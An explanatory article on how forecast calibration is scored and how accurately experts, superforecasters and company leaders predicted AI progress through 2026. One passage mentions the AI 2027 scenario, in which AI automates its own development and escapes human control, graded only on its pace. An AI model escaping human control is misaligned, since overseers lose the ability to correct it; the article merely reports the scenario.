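# Calibration of AI forecasts and overconfidence about available information

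## How calibration and overconfidence are measured

Calibration is how closely the probabilities people state match how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 70% chance, about 70% of them happen. Meteorologists developed the basic measures for rain forecasts, and researchers now apply them to forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI). These forecasts cover what AI systems will be able to do by a given date, how they will affect work and science, and when they will match people at most tasks. Governments and companies plan around them, so it matters whether events that an expert is 90% sure of happen 90% of the time or only 60%.

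Overconfidence here means too much certainty in either direction, so a person who was sure that AI would stall can be as overconfident as one who was sure that it would advance quickly. One suspected source is the illusion of information adequacy, psychologists' term for the tacit assumption that one has enough information to understand a situation. Someone who does not notice that facts are missing sees no reason to be less sure. Testing this idea on forecasts requires a way to score them.

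### Forecasts, questions and calibration curves

A probabilistic forecast gives an event a probability between 0 and 100% before anyone knows the outcome. The event has to be specific enough to score. "AI will get much better at mathematics" is too vague, but "an AI system will solve at least half of this named set of problems by 31 December" is specific enough. A question is resolved once its answer is known. Writing questions that resolve cleanly is hard even for professionals. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) estimate that the forecasting site Metaculus has had to annul roughly 8% of its questions.

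We can learn little about a forecaster from one resolved question, because a 70% forecast is compatible with the event happening or not happening. Bosse and colleagues note that it takes outcomes on many questions to distinguish a good 70% forecast from a poor 60% one. Ten questions are too few even when the difference is larger. When a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives ten events a 90% chance each, seven or fewer will happen about 7% of the time if the events are independent, and more often if they are positively correlated.

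To draw a calibration curve, a researcher groups many resolved forecasts by stated probability (everything near 60%, everything near 70%, and so on) and works out what share of each group came true. The curve plots stated probability on the horizontal axis and the share that came true on the vertical axis, so perfect calibration gives a diagonal line. Overconfidence usually appears as a run of points below the diagonal on the right-hand side, as when only 60% of the forecasts made at 80% came true. On the left-hand side, where the forecaster thought the events unlikely, overconfidence puts the points above the diagonal, as when events given a 10% chance happen a quarter of the time.

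In *Being Rational and Being Wrong* (2023), the philosopher Kevin Dorst drew a calibration curve from a quiz about the 20 most populous US cities. He showed each of 200 recruits 20 random pairs of these cities and asked which city was bigger and how sure they were, on a scale from 50% (a pure guess) to 100%. Their average confidence was 79.8%, while 68.0% of their answers were right.

A calibration curve can leave the diagonal because the forecasts are too extreme (over-extremity), or because they are all too high (over-prediction) or all too low (under-prediction). *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (2026) separates over-extremity from the other two faults in an experiment in which 300 novices judged how likely it was that a white blood cell in an image was a blast, an immature cell that can be a sign of cancer. In the opening phase, almost half of their answers were at or below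 10% or at or above 90%, but they classified only about 70% of the cells correctly. On the fitted curves, a stated 90% corresponded to a true frequency of about two-thirds. Over-extremity accounted for nearly all of the miscalibration in that phase. A forecaster who adds ten points to the probability of every claim of AI progress is over-predicting instead, and moving every answer towards 50% would not correct that.

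A useful score has to measure both calibration and discrimination, the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that do not. Calibration alone is easy to achieve. If half the questions on a list resolve yes, someone who answers 50% to all of them is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts are useless because they do not show which events are more likely.

### The Brier score

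Glenn Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau, wanted a score that forecasters could not play. Under the schemes of the time, he complained, a forecaster could find it easier to work out which announcement would score well than to work out what the weather would do. For a yes/no question the modern version of his score goes as follows. Take the stated probability, subtract 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, square the result, and average over all the questions. Zero is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. (Brier added up the errors for "rain" and "no rain" separately, so his own figures run from 0 to 2, twice the modern ones.)

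Suppose a forecaster gives each of ten events a 90% chance, and seven happen. Seven of the squared errors are (1 − 0.9)² = 0.01 and three are (0 − 0.9)² = 0.81. They add up to 2.50, so their average, the Brier score, is 0.25. Stating 70% every time would have given seven errors of 0.09 and three of 0.49, for a score of 0.21. The difference, 0.04, is (0.9 − 0.7)², the squared gap between the stated probability and the fraction of events that happened.

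The Brier score, where lower is better, is what statisticians call a proper scoring rule: forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probability they believe. Someone who believes that an event has a 70% chance and states a probability p should expect a score of 0.7 × (1 − p)² + 0.3 × p². This equals (p − 0.7)² + 0.21, which is lowest when p = 0.7. Exaggerating therefore worsens the expected score, and Brier wrote that a forecaster who puts down only zeros and ones without the skill to justify them "is fooling nobody but himself". Hedging toward 50% also worsens the expected score.

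Over a whole set of questions the score splits into parts:

Brier score = miscalibration − discrimination + base uncertainty

Miscalibration is the squared gap between each group's stated probability and the share of that group that came true, averaged over all the forecasts. Discrimination is the squared gap between each group's share and the overall share of events that happened, averaged in the same way. It is subtracted because it improves the score. Base uncertainty is b × (1 − b), where b is the overall share that happened. It depends only on the questions, so forecasters can't change it, and it peaks at 0.25 when half of the questions resolve yes. In the example of the ten events, there is only one group, so discrimination is zero. Miscalibration is 0.04 and base uncertainty is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, which again gives a score of 0.25.

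Between two perfectly calibrated forecasters, the one who discriminates better gets a lower, and so better, Brier score. If five of ten questions resolve yes, a forecaster who says 50% every time scores 0.25. Another gives 80% to five of the questions, four of which resolve yes, and 20% to the other five, one of which resolves yes. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the second scores 0.16 because discrimination takes 0.09 off the score. Brier's own example is similar, with ten rain forecasts and rain on three of the days. The forecaster scored 0.095 on the modern scale, while forecasting a 30% chance every day, the best possible constant forecast, would have scored 0.21.

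The novices who judged blood cells could tell them apart to a useful degree, but their overconfidence cancelled the benefit to their Brier scores. In one typical group, average miscalibration in the opening phase was 0.063 and average discrimination was 0.058. Half of the cells were blasts, so base uncertainty was 0.25. Adding miscalibration to base uncertainty and subtracting discrimination gives a Brier score of about 0.25, roughly what a person would get by answering 50% to every image.

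A Brier score is hard to interpret without knowing how hard the questions were. Bosse and colleagues scored AI systems' forecasts of world events on 1,499 questions from late 2025, and the best model in their main comparison, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, scored 0.134. About 29% of the questions resolved yes, so a constant forecast of 29% would have scored about 0.21, and 0.134 is a real improvement on that. If 95% of the questions in a set resolve no, a constant forecast of 5% scores below 0.05 without any skill. Comparing scores from different sets of questions is a common mistake, and it makes forecasters who had easier questions look better than they are.

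### The logarithmic score and near-certainty

The Brier score's maximum penalty for a single question is 1, so a forecaster who was 99.9% sure and wrong gets a penalty of 0.998, not much more than the 0.81 for one who was 90% sure and wrong. The logarithmic score penalizes such confident errors more heavily. Its penalty is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Like the Brier score, it is a proper scoring rule.

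| Stated probability of an event that then fails to happen | Brier penalty | Logarithmic penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.36 | 0.92 |
| 90% | 0.81 | 2.30 |
| 99% | 0.98 | 4.61 |
| 99.9% | 0.998 | 6.91 |
| 100% | 1 | infinite |

When a forecast is wrong, each extra nine in its stated probability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, adds 2.30 to the logarithmic penalty. A failed forecast of 100% receives an infinite penalty, which no later forecasts can offset. This helps with questions about rare disasters, where the difference between one chance in a hundred and one in a thousand can decide whether a precaution is worthwhile but barely changes the Brier score. The drawback is that a single bad miss can outweigh hundreds of good forecasts, so a ranking by logarithmic score may depend on one question.

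### Intervals and how often they hold the truth

Many questions about AI ask for a quantity or a date, and forecasters answer them with an interval, such as an 80% chance that a milestone falls between 2030 and 2045. Coverage measures how often these intervals contain the true value. Over many questions, 80% intervals should contain it about 80% of the time, and 90% intervals about 90% of the time. If they contain it less often, the intervals are too narrow.

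A forecaster can achieve 90% coverage with uninformative intervals, by answering "between zero and a trillion" to nine questions and giving an obviously wrong range for the tenth. A good test therefore also scores intervals on how narrow they are, or has forecasters give a full probability distribution.

In *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, Don Moore and Paul Healy (2008) had 82 Carnegie Mellon University students each take 18 trivia quizzes of ten questions. Before and after each quiz, the students used eleven sliders to divide 100% among the possible scores from 0 to 10, once for themselves and once for a randomly chosen earlier participant. They were paid by a quadratic rule, closely related to the Brier score, that rewarded honest answers most. From each set of probabilities, the researchers took the range of scores that came closest to a 90% interval. The students gave these ranges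 an average probability of 90.5%, but the actual score fell inside them 73.1% of the time.

The students' intervals held the right answer more often than the older literature would suggest. When researchers ask directly for 90% intervals around facts such as the length of the Nile, the intervals typically contain the answer 30% to 50% of the time. Knowledge seems to account for much of the difference, as the students' coverage was 55.1% before they had seen a quiz and 85.6% after they had taken it. Some of the early shortfall may come from the design, since a third of the quizzes were very easy and a third very hard, while the students expected a middling score of about 5.4. The design is a weaker explanation for the shortfall after the quiz, when the students knew what they had faced and coverage was still significantly lower than they claimed. They had some sense of when they were guessing,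 since their wider intervals went with larger errors (a correlation of 0.54 for their own scores), but they did not widen them enough.

### Three kinds of overconfidence

Moore and Healy ran this experiment because psychologists had been using "overconfidence" to mean three different things. A student who thinks she got five answers right when she got three is overestimating her performance. If she believes she came top of the class when half the class beat her, that is overplacement. If she is too certain that her estimate is right, whatever the estimate, that is overprecision. By their count, roughly 64% of empirical studies on overconfidence had looked at overestimation, 5% at overplacement and 31% at overprecision, and researchers routinely assumed that all three had the same causes.

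The quiz data contradict that assumption. On the easy quizzes, students scored 8.86 on average and believed they had scored 8.64, a slight underestimate, but they overplaced themselves relative to the other participant by about half a point. On the hard quizzes, they scored 0.71 and believed they had scored 1.50, an overestimate, but they underplaced themselves by 1.36 points. Across the 18 quizzes, overestimation and overplacement were negatively correlated (−0.64).

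Moore and Healy's explanation doesn't depend on vanity. People start a quiz with an expectation of their score and finish with a rough feeling for how they did, and a sensible estimate falls between the two. Suppose they expected a 5 and give that expectation a fifth of the weight. If they feel they scored 9 on an easy quiz, they will estimate 8.2, and if they feel they scored 1 on a hard one, they will estimate 1.8. The same reasonable rule makes the estimate too low on the easy quiz and too high on the hard one. People know even less about others' scores, so they keep those estimates closer to 5. That is why people think they did better than others on an easy quiz and worse on a hard one.

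Overprecision does not fit this account, and the two authors admit that their theory "has little to say" about it. They also found it in every case they examined: on easy, medium and hard quizzes, before and after the quiz, and in people's estimates of others as well as of themselves. It is the kind of overconfidence that matters most for forecasting, because somebody who asks when AI will reach a milestone needs to know how far to trust the forecaster's range, much more than whether the forecaster thinks highly of himself.

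Overprecision can also produce forecasts that are too low or too high. Suppose that in January the best AI system scores 20% on some test, and two people give 80% intervals for the best score by December. One is convinced that current methods have reached their limit and says 20% to 30%. The other expects a breakthrough and says 85% to 100%. In December the best system scores 55%. The sceptic missed by 25 points and the enthusiast by 30, and both excluded outcomes they had no good reason to rule out. One such miss is weak evidence of overprecision, since even well-calibrated 80% intervals miss about one time in five, but a long run of misses would be much stronger evidence.

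### What miscalibration does and does not prove

A poor calibration curve shows that people were wrong more often than they expected. Many psychologists conclude from this that those people were irrational, meaning more confident than their evidence justified. Dorst argues that this conclusion often doesn't follow, and his argument is good but limited.

The hard–easy effect, one of the most robust findings in the field, is that people are overconfident on hard tests and underconfident on easy ones. In his city quiz, Dorst called a question easy if more than 75% of the answers to it were right. People were 84.7% confident and 92.1% correct on the easy questions. On the hard ones they were 75.1% confident but only 45.2% correct, below the 50% expected from guessing. The standard interpretation is that people fail to adjust for difficulty.

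Dorst simulates an expert who can read the bias of any coin from its markings and who states that bias as her confidence that the coin will land heads. Over thousands of tests, with coins whose bias towards heads runs from 50% to 100%, she is perfectly calibrated. But on tests where only 60% of the coins landed heads, her average confidence is 72.7%, and on tests where 90% did, it is 77%. Sorting the tests by result therefore makes her look overconfident on hard tests and underconfident on easy ones, a hard–easy effect, even though she judged every coin correctly. This happens because a test with few heads usually reflects both weaker coins, which she can see, and bad luck, which she can't predict. It is a regression effect, related to the one behind the quiz estimates.

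The way a tester chooses questions can also make sensible people look overconfident. *Overconfidence in Overconfidence* (Dorst, 2020) describes an informal survey from an earlier draft. Dorst made up trivia questions, noticed how he was inclined to answer, and threw out the ones he got right, so a sensible person who shared his general knowledge was bound to do badly. Respondents averaged 64% confidence but got only 44% of the answers correct.

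The same test result can be evidence for or against overconfidence, depending on how tricky the questions were. Suppose someone is 80% confident in each of 50 answers, and 70% of them are right. Dorst starts from a 37.5% chance that such a person is substantially overconfident. On a fair random test, the result raises that chance to 78%. If we also learn that the questions were tricky enough to lower a rational person's expected accuracy by ten percentage points, the same result lowers the chance from 37.5% to 22%.

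Dorst extends the argument to intervals. A 90% interval amounts to two claims held with 95% confidence, that the truth lies above the lower end and that it lies below the upper end. On hard questions, often only about 75% of the claims people make with 95% confidence are true. The truth cannot fall outside both ends at once, so the two 25% miss rates add, and a 90% interval misses half the time, which is about what the older studies found. In an online reply to a reader, Dorst adds that, to his knowledge, most interval studies do not pay people in a way that makes honest intervals their best policy. This concern does not apply to Moore and Healy, who did pay for honesty and still found ranges that were too narrow.

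Dorst compared his participants' calibration curves with those of a perfectly rational judge as well as with the diagonal, which represents perfect calibration. The participants' curves were flatter than the judge's, so they fell short of perfect rationality, but by less than a comparison with the diagonal implies. He also grants that calibration scores are an excellent guide to how wrong past judgments were and how to improve future ones. That is most of what matters to anyone who has to act on a forecast, because a minister who plans around an expert's 90% is no better off for learning that the expert reasoned perfectly from misleading evidence.

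The objection does change which gaps to believe. The 12-point gap over all the questions, which Dorst drew at random, is the fair estimate. The 30-point gap comes from the hard city questions, a subset he sorted out after seeing the answers, so it would be a mistake to cut one's confidence by 30 points because of it. Likewise, a list of AI milestones that an analyst compiled because they surprised people would make any forecaster look overconfident, even a very good one. A forecasting record is stronger evidence when someone fixed the questions in advance and scored every one.

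## How accurate forecasts of AI capabilities have been

Forecasts of AI capabilities are easier to check than most forecasts because researchers measure capabilities with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems used to score AI systems. A forecaster can predict the best score any system will have reached by a given date, and anyone can look up the result afterwards. Since 2021, several organisers have collected such forecasts from people with good forecasting records or relevant expertise. Most of these people underestimated progress, especially in mathematics. A few groups made forecasts that were close to the results, and some company leaders predicted faster progress than occurred.

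### The first benchmark forecasts

In 2021 the Berkeley computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts on Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accuracy. The forecasters predicted the best score on four benchmarks at the end of June in each of the next four years. Two of the benchmarks, MATH (contest problems that need a written answer) and MMLU (multiple-choice exams from high-school to postgraduate level), became standard tests of progress. The best system at the time scored about 7% on MATH. The forecasters expected 12.7% by June 2022, but the actual figure was 50.3%. The best MMLU score was also far above the range they predicted. Progress was slower than forecast on a test of how well image classifiers resist deliberately altered pictures, where the best system reached 66.6% against a forecast of 70.4%.

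The second year is more instructive because everyone knew about the first miss by then. In *AI forecasting two years in*, Steinhardt (2023) scored forecasts made in the summer of 2022 for June 2023. Hypermind's forecasters did well on MATH, but the MMLU result again fell far outside their distribution. A month before their forecasts closed, Steinhardt had publicly warned that their median of 72.5% looked too low. He estimated that combining the strengths of two existing systems would have given 74.2%. The forecasters had access to this information but either missed it or gave it too little weight. The software may also have made their distributions narrower, since one participant recalled that an earlier version of the site capped how wide a distribution people could enter.

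Steinhardt's own forecasts were more accurate. The MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of his distribution and the MMLU result at the 66th. The Metaculus crowd did about as well. He admits that two questions are a very small sample.

AI researchers have not always expected progress to be slower than it was. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* (2023) looks back at a survey from six years before ChatGPT, in which 352 AI scientists predicted when AI would reach 32 milestones, and judges their answers as a whole "just right". An analysis of forecasts from a Metaculus tournament with cash prizes, published by the funder Open Philanthropy, found that forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated the growth of computing power and research output. Its author warned that nobody else had thoroughly checked them, but the results suggest that these forecasters were not pessimistic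 about AI in general.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) is a better test because its organisers fixed 172 questions in advance and scored every one that resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit, ran it in 2022 with 169 participants. Some were superforecasters, people chosen for high accuracy in earlier tournaments, mostly on geopolitics. The others were experts in AI, climate, nuclear weapons or disease. Participants tried to persuade each other where their forecasts differed. By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had resolved.

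Four of the outcomes concern what AI systems can do. Three are scores on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY (a test of reading comprehension on long texts). The fourth is a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the world's leading mathematics contest for school pupils. AI systems reached gold-medal standard there in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025) gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened.

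| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The first three rows need more careful interpretation than the fourth because a benchmark score can fall anywhere from 0 to 100%. A probability for "the outcome" has to refer to some range of scores, and it shrinks as the range gets narrower. Someone who splits the possible scores into five equally likely bands will give only 20% to the band that comes up, and may still be perfectly calibrated. The domain experts' 21% and 25% could therefore be less of a failure than they look. But every result was better than both groups had expected, and this consistent error in one direction does count against them.

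The Olympiad question has no such ambiguity, because the medal either came by that date or did not. When an event happens, the logarithmic score gives a penalty of 3.8 points to a forecaster who put its probability at 2.3%, 2.5 points to one who said 8.6%, and 0.7 to one who said 50%. One such miss proves little. It is stronger evidence alongside the other three, but the four are not independent tests, because two measure skill at contest mathematics and all four depend on progress in the same kind of language model.

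Steinhardt examined the forecasters' upper limits in the same tournament. In the first stage, which ended around July 2022, the superforecasters' 95th percentile for MATH in 2024 was 55%, so they saw only a 5% chance of a higher score. That month a Google system called Minerva raised the record from 7% to 50%, and by June 2023 the best score under the question's rules was 69.6%. The superforecasters raised their numbers in the second stage. Steinhardt compared their final limits with the Metaculus forecast of August 2023, which still implied a 25% chance that MATH would exceed the superforecasters' 95th percentile and a 50% chance that MMLU would. For the domain experts, the figures were 15% and 30%. If a 95th percentile is calibrated, that chance should be 5%. This comparison uses one forecast to judge another, but it shows overprecision in both groups, and more of it among the superforecasters.

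Although the experts were more accurate on AI, the two groups were almost equally accurate across all the tournament's resolved questions. The gap between the best and the worst group of participants was 0.18 standard deviations and not statistically significant. Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology, the opposite of their error on AI, so a general skepticism about new technology would not explain both errors. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among domain experts. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the median forecasts were 0.32 million and 0.60 million, respectively.

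Superforecasters and experts both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, roughly the third percentile. But individual forecasters did not beat either of two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that continued the past rate of change (trend extrapolation). Assuming no change would have been a terrible forecast for MATH, but many questions asked about unlikely events that did not happen or about quantities that move slowly. The Institute gives this mix of questions as part of the reason forecasters did not beat the rules.

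Median forecasts were about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. Weak evidence suggests that they beat the no-change rule, but they did not beat trend extrapolation. A median removes errors that differ from person to person, but if nearly everyone's forecast is too low, the median will be too low as well, as it was on the AI questions.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

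In June 2025 the Institute started a second project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which is devoted entirely to AI. Its organisers survey the same people every month and plan to continue until 2028. According to the paper that sets out the design, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), they sought the prominent experts policymakers would be most likely to consult. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports answers from 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public, collected in August and September 2025. The experts were 63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 researchers at policy think tanks.

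This design fixes two weaknesses of the XPT by including many more experts and running monthly rounds, which show how people revise their views when a result surprises them. Most of the questions are still open, but AI systems have already passed the typical forecast on three widely watched measures of capability.

FrontierMath is a set of extremely hard mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check. Only 23% of LEAP's experts and 6% of the public expected AI systems to solve nearly all of the problems by the end of 2030. One panelist, the writer Benjamin Todd, forecast scores of 32% for the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, which was higher than most. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) reports that the best system had reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Epoch AI, the research group that maintains the test, issued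 a corrected version in June 2026 to deal with errors in 42% of the problems, so earlier and later scores are not strictly comparable. The correction doesn't explain why the forecasts were too low, because the best system had already passed Todd's figure for 2026 a year early on the old version.

The second measure, LiveCodeBench Pro, tests AI systems on difficult programming problems. In late 2025 the median LEAP expert forecast a best score of 14% on its hard section in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% shortly after the survey closed, five years ahead of the median forecast. Todd gives a much higher result, 53% by the end of 2025. The Institute's figure is for problems from the third quarter of 2025. Todd does not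 name a problem set, and the benchmark's organisers keep replacing the problems, so the two results may come from different sets.

A reader's comment under the Institute's post gives reason to doubt both percentages. By this reader's count, the hard section had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2's 33% means it solved five. When the panel made its forecasts, the four best models had each solved one problem, for a total of three different problems. Each extra problem adds almost seven percentage points, and the median forecast for 2026 amounted to two problems out of 15. The experts' forecasts were still too low, but "five years early" overstates a gain of a few problems. Forecasts also varied a good deal, and a quarter of the superforecasters expected at least 60% by 2030.

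The third measure is the 80% time horizon from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. It is the length of task that an AI system completes 80% of the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Todd reports that most forecasters expected the horizon to reach three hours by the end of 2026, and that it did so in April. He forecast six hours by the end of the year, with a range of about five to nine, and considers that forecast on track.

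The superforecasters were the boldest group on one question, how well AI would do on ForecastBench, a benchmark on which AI systems predict real events. In a LEAP round published in February 2026, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the superforecasters' own score by 2028. *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026), from Good Judgment, the company that organises professional superforecasters, objects that the Institute's summary gives a very different picture from the full report. By July, the Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026) reported that the two were probably level. That conclusion was based partly on preliminary rankings, and the forecast was for AI to beat the superforecasters rather than match them, so 2028 may turn out to be only slightly too late.

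All of these LEAP results are biased toward showing underestimates, because some of the questions are still open. Suppose a panelist predicts that the best score at the end of 2026 will be 32%. A system that scores 40% proves the forecast too low, even if it appears a year early, but the forecast can't be proved too high until the year is over. Underestimates will therefore make up a larger share of a list drawn up in October 2026 than of the same list in January 2027. The misses on FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro are large enough to be real, but the proportion of LEAP forecasts that underestimated progress is still unknown.

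### Forecasts that came close

The most accurate forecasts of AI benchmark results came from readers and X followers of AI Digest, a website about AI trends. Around the start of 2025, 421 of them accepted its invitation to forecast the year ahead. Nearly three-quarters said they had some professional or academic experience of AI, usually five years or less. Half expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030, so the group generally expected fast progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* (2026) compares their median forecasts with the results.

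| Benchmark | Best score at the start | Median forecast | Result at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software faults) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

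A score of 1 on RE-Bench matches human experts, so the median forecast of 1.1 meant that the crowd expected AI to overtake them within the year, and it did. The RE-Bench and FrontierMath forecasts were almost exact. The crowd's forecasts were 20 points too low on Cybench, about 13 too low on OSWorld and 7 too high on SWE-bench Verified. Four of the five results were above the forecast, two of them only slightly, which is a much milder version of the XPT pattern.

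Respondents to the AI Digest survey forecast 40% on FrontierMath for the end of 2025. More than half a year later, with more results to go on, Todd forecast 32% for the end of 2026, and most LEAP panelists forecast less than that. Within the survey, however, people who expected faster progress did not forecast better. Those who expected human-level machines by 2030 scored slightly worse than those who expected them later, though the difference was not significant.

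A median forecast can also be accurate when some respondents reason poorly. The best attainable scores on the RE-Bench problems average about 1.82, which anyone could calculate from the notes supplied with the survey, yet some respondents forecast a higher score. Based on their written explanations, Epoch's analyst suspects that they had not considered the limit. On SWE-bench Verified, some respondents seem to have reasoned from an outdated record of 55%, because the organisers did not update the reference figures until several weeks after the survey opened. Other respondents' errors offset both mistakes, so the medians stayed accurate.

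The same crowd also estimated the probability that OpenAI would raise its official danger rating for its own models in several areas. The medians were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for the ability to act autonomously and 30% for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. All three ratings went up. OpenAI dropped a fourth category, persuasion, so that question had no answer. The three forecasts have an average Brier score of 0.26, about the same as answering 50% each time. Most of the error comes from the weapons question. Many respondents thought that models would struggle to invent truly new threats, which seems to have been right, but OpenAI's rule also covered giving meaningful help to people with only basic training, and they did not expect that.

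One forecaster's record for 2026 shows that someone can misjudge the speed of AI progress and still give sensible probabilities. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), a mid-August post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, reviews ten predictions its author made in mid-January, two in each of five categories. In each pair, the author gave AI an 80% chance of managing the easier task by the end of the year and a 20% chance of managing the harder one. AI models helped score the predictions.

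By then, AI had done or probably done three of the five easier tasks: finishing a Pokémon game about as well as a ten-year-old, making a simple story game from a one-paragraph prompt, and solving the hardest problem at the 2026 Olympiad, where several AI systems got perfect scores. It was unclear whether AI could organise a child's birthday party, and it was close to making a coherent four-minute film. AI had arguably done only one of the five harder tasks, producing a publishable mathematics paper, and that depends on whether the AI has to write the paper or just find the proof. It was nowhere near organising a wedding for 100 guests.

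If the forecasts are calibrated, AI should complete about four of the easier tasks and one of the harder ones by the end of the year, and results so far are roughly on track for that. The author nonetheless feels that AI is reaching milestones 30% to 50% faster than predicted, with mathematics furthest ahead. Both can be true, because an 80% forecast allows for some surprise. The author also notes that the tasks were chosen partly because they are easy to specify, which makes them easier for AI systems.

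### Forecasts that ran too fast

In March 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, said that AI could be writing 90% of code within three to six months, or by September 2025 at the latest. AI Forecast Ledger, a website that grades well-known predictions, marks the claim as missed in *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026). Even at Anthropic, one of the places most likely to reach 90% first, the share rose more slowly than he had predicted. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), the company reported that Claude wrote over 80% of the code it merged in May 2026, eight months after the deadline.

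The Ledger has settled five predictions and graded four as misses, all because they overestimated AI progress. The misses are Amodei's prediction, Geoffrey Hinton's that AI would make radiologists obsolete, Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. The one correct prediction was the Olympiad gold medal. One in five is a poor rate, but the Ledger's compilers look for the most attention-grabbing predictions, which tend to be extreme. Dorst's trick questions involve the same selection problem, but here it makes optimists look less accurate.

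Most of these claims can't be scored for calibration because they came without a probability. Musk called his "increasingly likely". Whether Altman's came true depends on what counts as joining a workforce. When a company leader says that something "could" happen within six months, the claim isn't false if it doesn't happen, but people will remember the date and forget the "could". Several leaders named dates that proved too early, but nobody can tell how confident they were.

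The scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is a much more detailed forecast. In it, a small group of forecasters now known as the AI Futures Project described month by month how AI might automate its own development and escape human control. Todd cites an estimate from the group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that events have moved at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace. At that rate, a development the scenario placed ten months after publication would arrive after about 11 to 14 months.

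That is a good result for a document that many readers took as science fiction, though the people who wrote it also did the grading. They meant the scenario as the single most likely course of events, and their median dates were later. The most likely date for a milestone usually comes before the median one, because delays can last decades while progress can only be so much faster. The authors should therefore have expected events to fall somewhat behind the scenario. The pace so far is also little evidence about the scenario's most dramatic events, which are set later than anyone can yet grade.

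### Unsolved problems in mathematics

The widest gap between forecast and claimed result is in research mathematics. In December 2024, AI Impacts surveyed more than 1,000 people who had published at top AI conferences. According to Todd, their median forecast for when AI would solve an open math problem on the level of the Millennium Prize Problems was about 2054. These are seven famous problems, chosen in 2000, that each carry a $1 million prize. In September 2026, about 28 years before the median forecast, OpenAI announced that an AI system had solved one of them, the problem about the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow.

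A median gives only the date by which people saw an even chance, which isn't enough to judge how surprised they should be. If the chance were the same every year, a median of 2054 would imply a little over 2% a year and about 4% by September 2026. LEAP's experts were more hopeful: in the late summer of 2025, their median was a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially assist in solving, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040, and a quarter of them put it at 81% or more. On the same assumption, 60% comes to about 6% a year. Todd, who was bullish on most things, gave 7% by the end of 2027 and now calls that "woefully off". He had expected a gap between solving hard problems with known answers and finding something new. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was one of the few who got it right. The AI critic Gary Marcus dismissed his July 2025 forecast as "pure fantasy".

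It is too early to count the Millennium forecasts as misses, because mathematicians are still checking the relevant proofs. Nobody has formally validated the Navier–Stokes result, and Todd expects that validation could take several years.

The evidence is stronger for less famous open problems. According to Planned Obsolescence, AI agents had found proofs or counterexamples for more than a dozen open questions by August 2026, and formal proof checkers (programs that test every logical step) had confirmed them. In October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts under the title *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Many come with proofs that a computer can check, and the company says the others may contain errors. So AI systems have solved some open problems decades before the researchers' median forecast for a famous one. The size of the researchers' error depends on how famous a problem had to be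 to count.

### Comparing the groups

Todd is one of the few people to have compared all these groups. He concludes that superforecasters and the public most underestimated AI progress over the 18 months to October 2026, that AI experts underestimated it less, and that company leaders were too optimistic, but "only a little". He says that anyone who expected what the leaders promised in six months to take six to 18 months would have done pretty well.

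Todd scores his own forecasts and chose which questions to discuss. He had argued in March 2025 that human-level AI by 2030 was a serious possibility, so his conclusion that events moved faster than the doubters expected also favours his own view. To his credit, he judges himself strictly. He counts about three of his informal predictions from that spring as on track and three or four as too slow. Of his five formal forecasts for LEAP, he places three within his stated range, though some of those are provisional because they concern the end of 2026. The other two were much too slow.

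His leniency toward company leaders is harder to accept. When something promised in six months takes 18, it has taken three times as long, which is a large error for an employer deciding whether to hire programmers. A one-year miss is smaller than the median LEAP expert's five-year miss on LiveCodeBench Pro, but the leaders were predicting only the next few months, so they had much less room to be wrong.

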